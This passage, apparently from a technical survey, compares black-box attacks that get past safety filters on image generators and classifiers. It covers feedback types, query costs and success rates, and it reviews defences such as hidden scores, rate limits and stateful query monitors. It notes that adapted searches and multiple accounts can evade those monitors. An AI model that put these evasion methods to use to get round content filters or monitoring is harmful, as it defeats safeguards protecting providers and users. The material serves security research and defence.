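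The text filter's separate verdict on the prompt seems to matter more than the image filter's graded score. With a text classifier and Stable Diffusion's image filter both active, 29.5% of the prompts produced at least one picture in four attempts that Q16 classified as harmful. The rate fell to 23.5% when Liu and colleagues removed the image filter's score from the search, and to 13.5% when they removed the text filter's verdict. Some commercial services reveal whether they blocked the prompt or the picture, so an outside tester could sometimes get the text filter's verdict.

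TCBS-Attack averaged 532 queries per prompt, with a limit of 1,000. Liu and colleagues also report a 73.3% success rate on DALL-E 3, but the prompts appear to come from the search on Stable Diffusion, so this doesn't show that the method can search using DALL-E 3's responses. DiffZOO and SneakyPrompt had the same success rate there, and unaltered prompts from a public collection reached 60.0%.

### Noisy verdicts

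When a filter checks pictures, the same prompt may pass once and fail the next time, as SneakyPrompt's reused prompts did, so the tester has to estimate how often each prompt passes. To tell two prompts with pass rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ apart, at 5% significance and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the tester needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

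queries for each prompt. For rates of 30% and 40%, $n$ is about 350, or 700 queries for one comparison. A search may make hundreds of comparisons.

A program can work with less certainty, because a later round may correct a mistake. With 20 queries per prompt, the better prompt scores higher about 70% of the time, the two tie about 10% of the time, and the worse one scores higher the remaining 20%. Large differences also take far fewer queries to detect than small ones. About a dozen per prompt are enough to distinguish rates of 10% and 60%.

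### Several filters, one answer

Many services that use several filters return a single answer. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models Through Cracks*, write the joint verdict as

$$h(x) = \max_k h_k(x)$$

where $h_k(x)$ is 1 if filter $k$ blocks the input and 0 if it allows it. One objection is enough to block the query, and the tester can't see which filter raised it.

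A single yes-or-no answer doesn't show which filter blocked a request. Suppose a service has a word list that blocks "tabby" and an image check that blocks cats. A tester replaces "tabby" with "small striped pet". The new prompt gets past the word list, but the generator draws a cat and the image check blocks it. The tester gets the same answer as before, so a program that relies on that answer would detect no progress and might discard the new wording. If the service gave a separate verdict for each filter, the program could keep the wording and work on the picture.

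Changing an input to get past one filter can also make another filter more likely to flag it. Wen and colleagues give the example of disguised keywords, which may get past a word list but produce unnatural text that another filter is more likely to flag.

Adding a filter can lower the share of prompts that pass but never raise it. If one filter allows 20% of prompts and a second allows 10%, the share that passes both ranges from 0%, if they allow entirely different prompts, to 10%, if every prompt the second allows also passes the first. If the filters act independently, 2% pass both, and the average number of queries needed for a first success rises from 10 with the second filter alone to 50.

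Wen and colleagues' system tries to recover the information missing from a yes-or-no answer by running surrogate filters and assuming that the target blocks the same kinds of feature. Its diagnosis of the target is therefore a guess. Of the eight earlier methods they compare, only JailFuzzer guides its search by success or failure alone. Most image-generator studies described as black-box have used more information than a yes-or-no answer.

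### The cases side by side

The table gives one representative result for each case, along with DiffZOO, TCBS-Attack and a newer label-only search.

| Test | Feedback used | Judge of the result | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian red teaming, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Graded score, even for blockable pictures | The filter itself | 5,000 in total | 71.34% of queries gave a harmful picture |
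| TCBS-Attack, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Text verdict and graded image score | Q16 | 532 per prompt | 29.5% of prompts gave a harmful picture in four tries |
| DiffZOO, altered Stable Diffusion | Pictures, never refused | NudeNet | Not reported | 58.33% success for nudity |
| SneakyPrompt, DALL-E 2 | Verdict, and a picture if allowed | The target's verdict | 24.5 per prompt | 57.15% of prompts allowed |
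| RPG-RT, Stable Diffusion's filter | Verdict, and a picture if allowed | NudeNet | 9,000 for training | 43.16% of pictures allowed and harmful |
| AUTEUR, ElevenLabs | Verdict, and a sound if allowed | An audio-language model | 5.16 per case, after training | 73.8% of cases |
| Boundary Attack, ResNet-50 | Label | Size of the change | 1.2 million per picture | Changes about as small as with gradients |
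| ADBA, six classifiers | Label | Size of the change | 198 to 686 per picture | At least 99.3% within the limit |
| Occam, Google speech | Transcript | Transcript, and noise level | 10,000 per recording | All succeeded, at 15.33 dB |
| MTTM, Google text filter | None used to guide the tests | People, for a sample | One per altered copy | 56% of abusive copies allowed, on average |

The units in the result column vary among queries, prompts, pictures and test cases. SneakyPrompt's figure may include allowed pictures that weren't harmful. The Boundary Attack and Occam start from an input that already succeeds, so the useful measures for them are the number of queries and the size of the remaining change. RPG-RT uses its 9,000 queries once, for training.

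The same method can score very differently in two studies. DiffZOO succeeded on 58.33% of nudity requests and 93.33% of violence requests in its own tests, but Liu and colleagues, using Q16, found harmful pictures for only 7.5% of its prompts. Their tests added a text classifier and an image filter, and also used different requests.

The table therefore can't show how much a search loses when the feedback gets poorer. The comparison by Ilyas and colleagues is better evidence, because the classifier, the goal and most of the method stayed the same. The closest equivalent for image generators is a test of MIND, which needed about 1.6 times as many queries when it received yes-or-no signals instead of detailed ones. That is a much smaller loss than in the Ilyas comparison, perhaps because a language model that rewrites prompts can already predict fairly well which changes are likely to help.

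### Does hiding the scores protect a service?

Hiding scores makes a search more expensive. In 2018, according to Ilyas and colleagues, Clarifai's unsafe-image detector cost $2.40 per 1,000 predictions after the first 2,500, which were free. If the detector had been as hard to fool as their ImageNet classifier, their search would have cost about $22 with full scores and nearly $6,500 with labels only. But a label-only search that takes 700 queries would have been free.

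A tester who sees only some of the scores loses much of the advantage of seeing them all. With only the top label's score, the search needed about four times as many queries as it did with every label's score. Ilyas and colleagues also fooled Google's commercial image classifier, which returned scores for a limited number of labels, with no explanation of what the scores meant. Rounding the scores hides small changes from the tester but not larger ones.

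As with speech services, hiding the scores does not protect a filter against inputs prepared entirely on surrogate models. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, February 2026) showed that yes-or-no answers alone were also enough to get past text classifiers guarding language models.

Honest users lose something too, since developers who build on a moderation service use its scores to set their own thresholds.

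### Rate limits and query monitoring

A service can also limit how many queries each user sends. Chen and colleagues reported in 2019 that Google's image service allowed 1,800 a minute per user. At that rate, even the largest search above, with 2.7 million queries, would take 25 hours, so the limit would hardly have slowed it. With a limit of 100 a day, the same search would take 74 years, but a 700-query search would still finish in a week.

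A service can monitor for the pattern of a search instead of its volume. Chen and colleagues proposed storing a compact summary of each picture a user submits and comparing every new one with the 50 most similar in that user's history. If the average distance to those 50 is too small, the service closes the account. They set the threshold so that the monitor would flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures.

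Chen and colleagues tested the monitor on small pictures of 32 × 32 pixels. The Boundary Attack still succeeded every time, but it took 14,720 queries and triggered 288 detections on average, so it would have used up hundreds of accounts for one picture. The search by Ilyas and colleagues triggered 6,377 detections. When Chen and colleagues disguised the queries, their most effective version triggered 97 detections and succeeded 76% of the time. They estimated that avoiding detection altogether would raise the cost of one altered picture from about $20 to $1,500.

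This monitor can't detect a search that runs on a surrogate, or stop someone who will accept any error. The classifier was 92% accurate, so it would misclassify about one ordinary picture in 13 anyway. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) notes that such monitors assume the service can link queries to one person. According to *Blacklight* (2020), the 2019 monitor detects only a small proportion of a search's queries, which leaves it open to someone with several accounts. That paper's detector, also called Blacklight, compares each query with those of all users.

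In later tests, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023, *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*) adapted existing searches to evade four monitors, including Blacklight, and raised the searches' success rate from almost 0% to almost 100%.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (June 2026) describes a monitor that first looks for similar queries and then examines how the classifier's scores change over time. Each query in a search depends on earlier answers, so the scores are related in a way that scores for ordinary similar pictures usually aren't. The service can run this second check even if it hides the scores from users. The monitor detected up to 100% of searches with a false-positive rate of at most 6%, compared with 97% and 42% for an earlier monitor. The new monitor also worked against the kind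 of adapted search that Feng and colleagues had used.

All these monitors compare pictures or other fixed inputs. A service would need a different measure of similarity for prompts. SneakyPrompt's queries share most of their wording and might be easy to spot, but Bayesian red teaming is designed to spread its queries over different prompts.

### The cost to honest users and testers

A false-positive rate of 6% is still high if hostile searches are rare. Suppose one in 1,000 sequences of queries is a hostile search. A monitor that catches every hostile search would flag that one and about 60 harmless sequences. With a false-positive rate of 42%, it would flag about 420 harmless sequences. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) also warns that harmless queries can be unexpectedly similar. Stills from a security camera are one example. Queries from a designer who makes twenty small revisions to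 the same picture could also look much like those from a search program.

An honest tester's queries look like an attacker's by design, so a service may close the tester's account before the test is finished. If the service closes an account after ten blocked queries and the filter blocks 99% of what the tester sends, the test will usually end after about ten queries, which gives only about a 10% chance of finding a failure that occurs 1% of the time. Even if the tester could send 50 queries and found no failures, the true failure rate could still be almost 6%.

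A researcher who follows a service's rules has to stop at the query limit, but someone who ignores them can get around it by opening more accounts. If the test is slow, the provider may also change the filter before it is finished.

Services can exempt approved testers from bans. Davies and colleagues tested OpenAI's classifier using exempt accounts, and they note that repeated flags would probably have closed an ordinary account. They recommend that providers monitor queries in batches as well as individually, which would make exemptions more important for outside testers.
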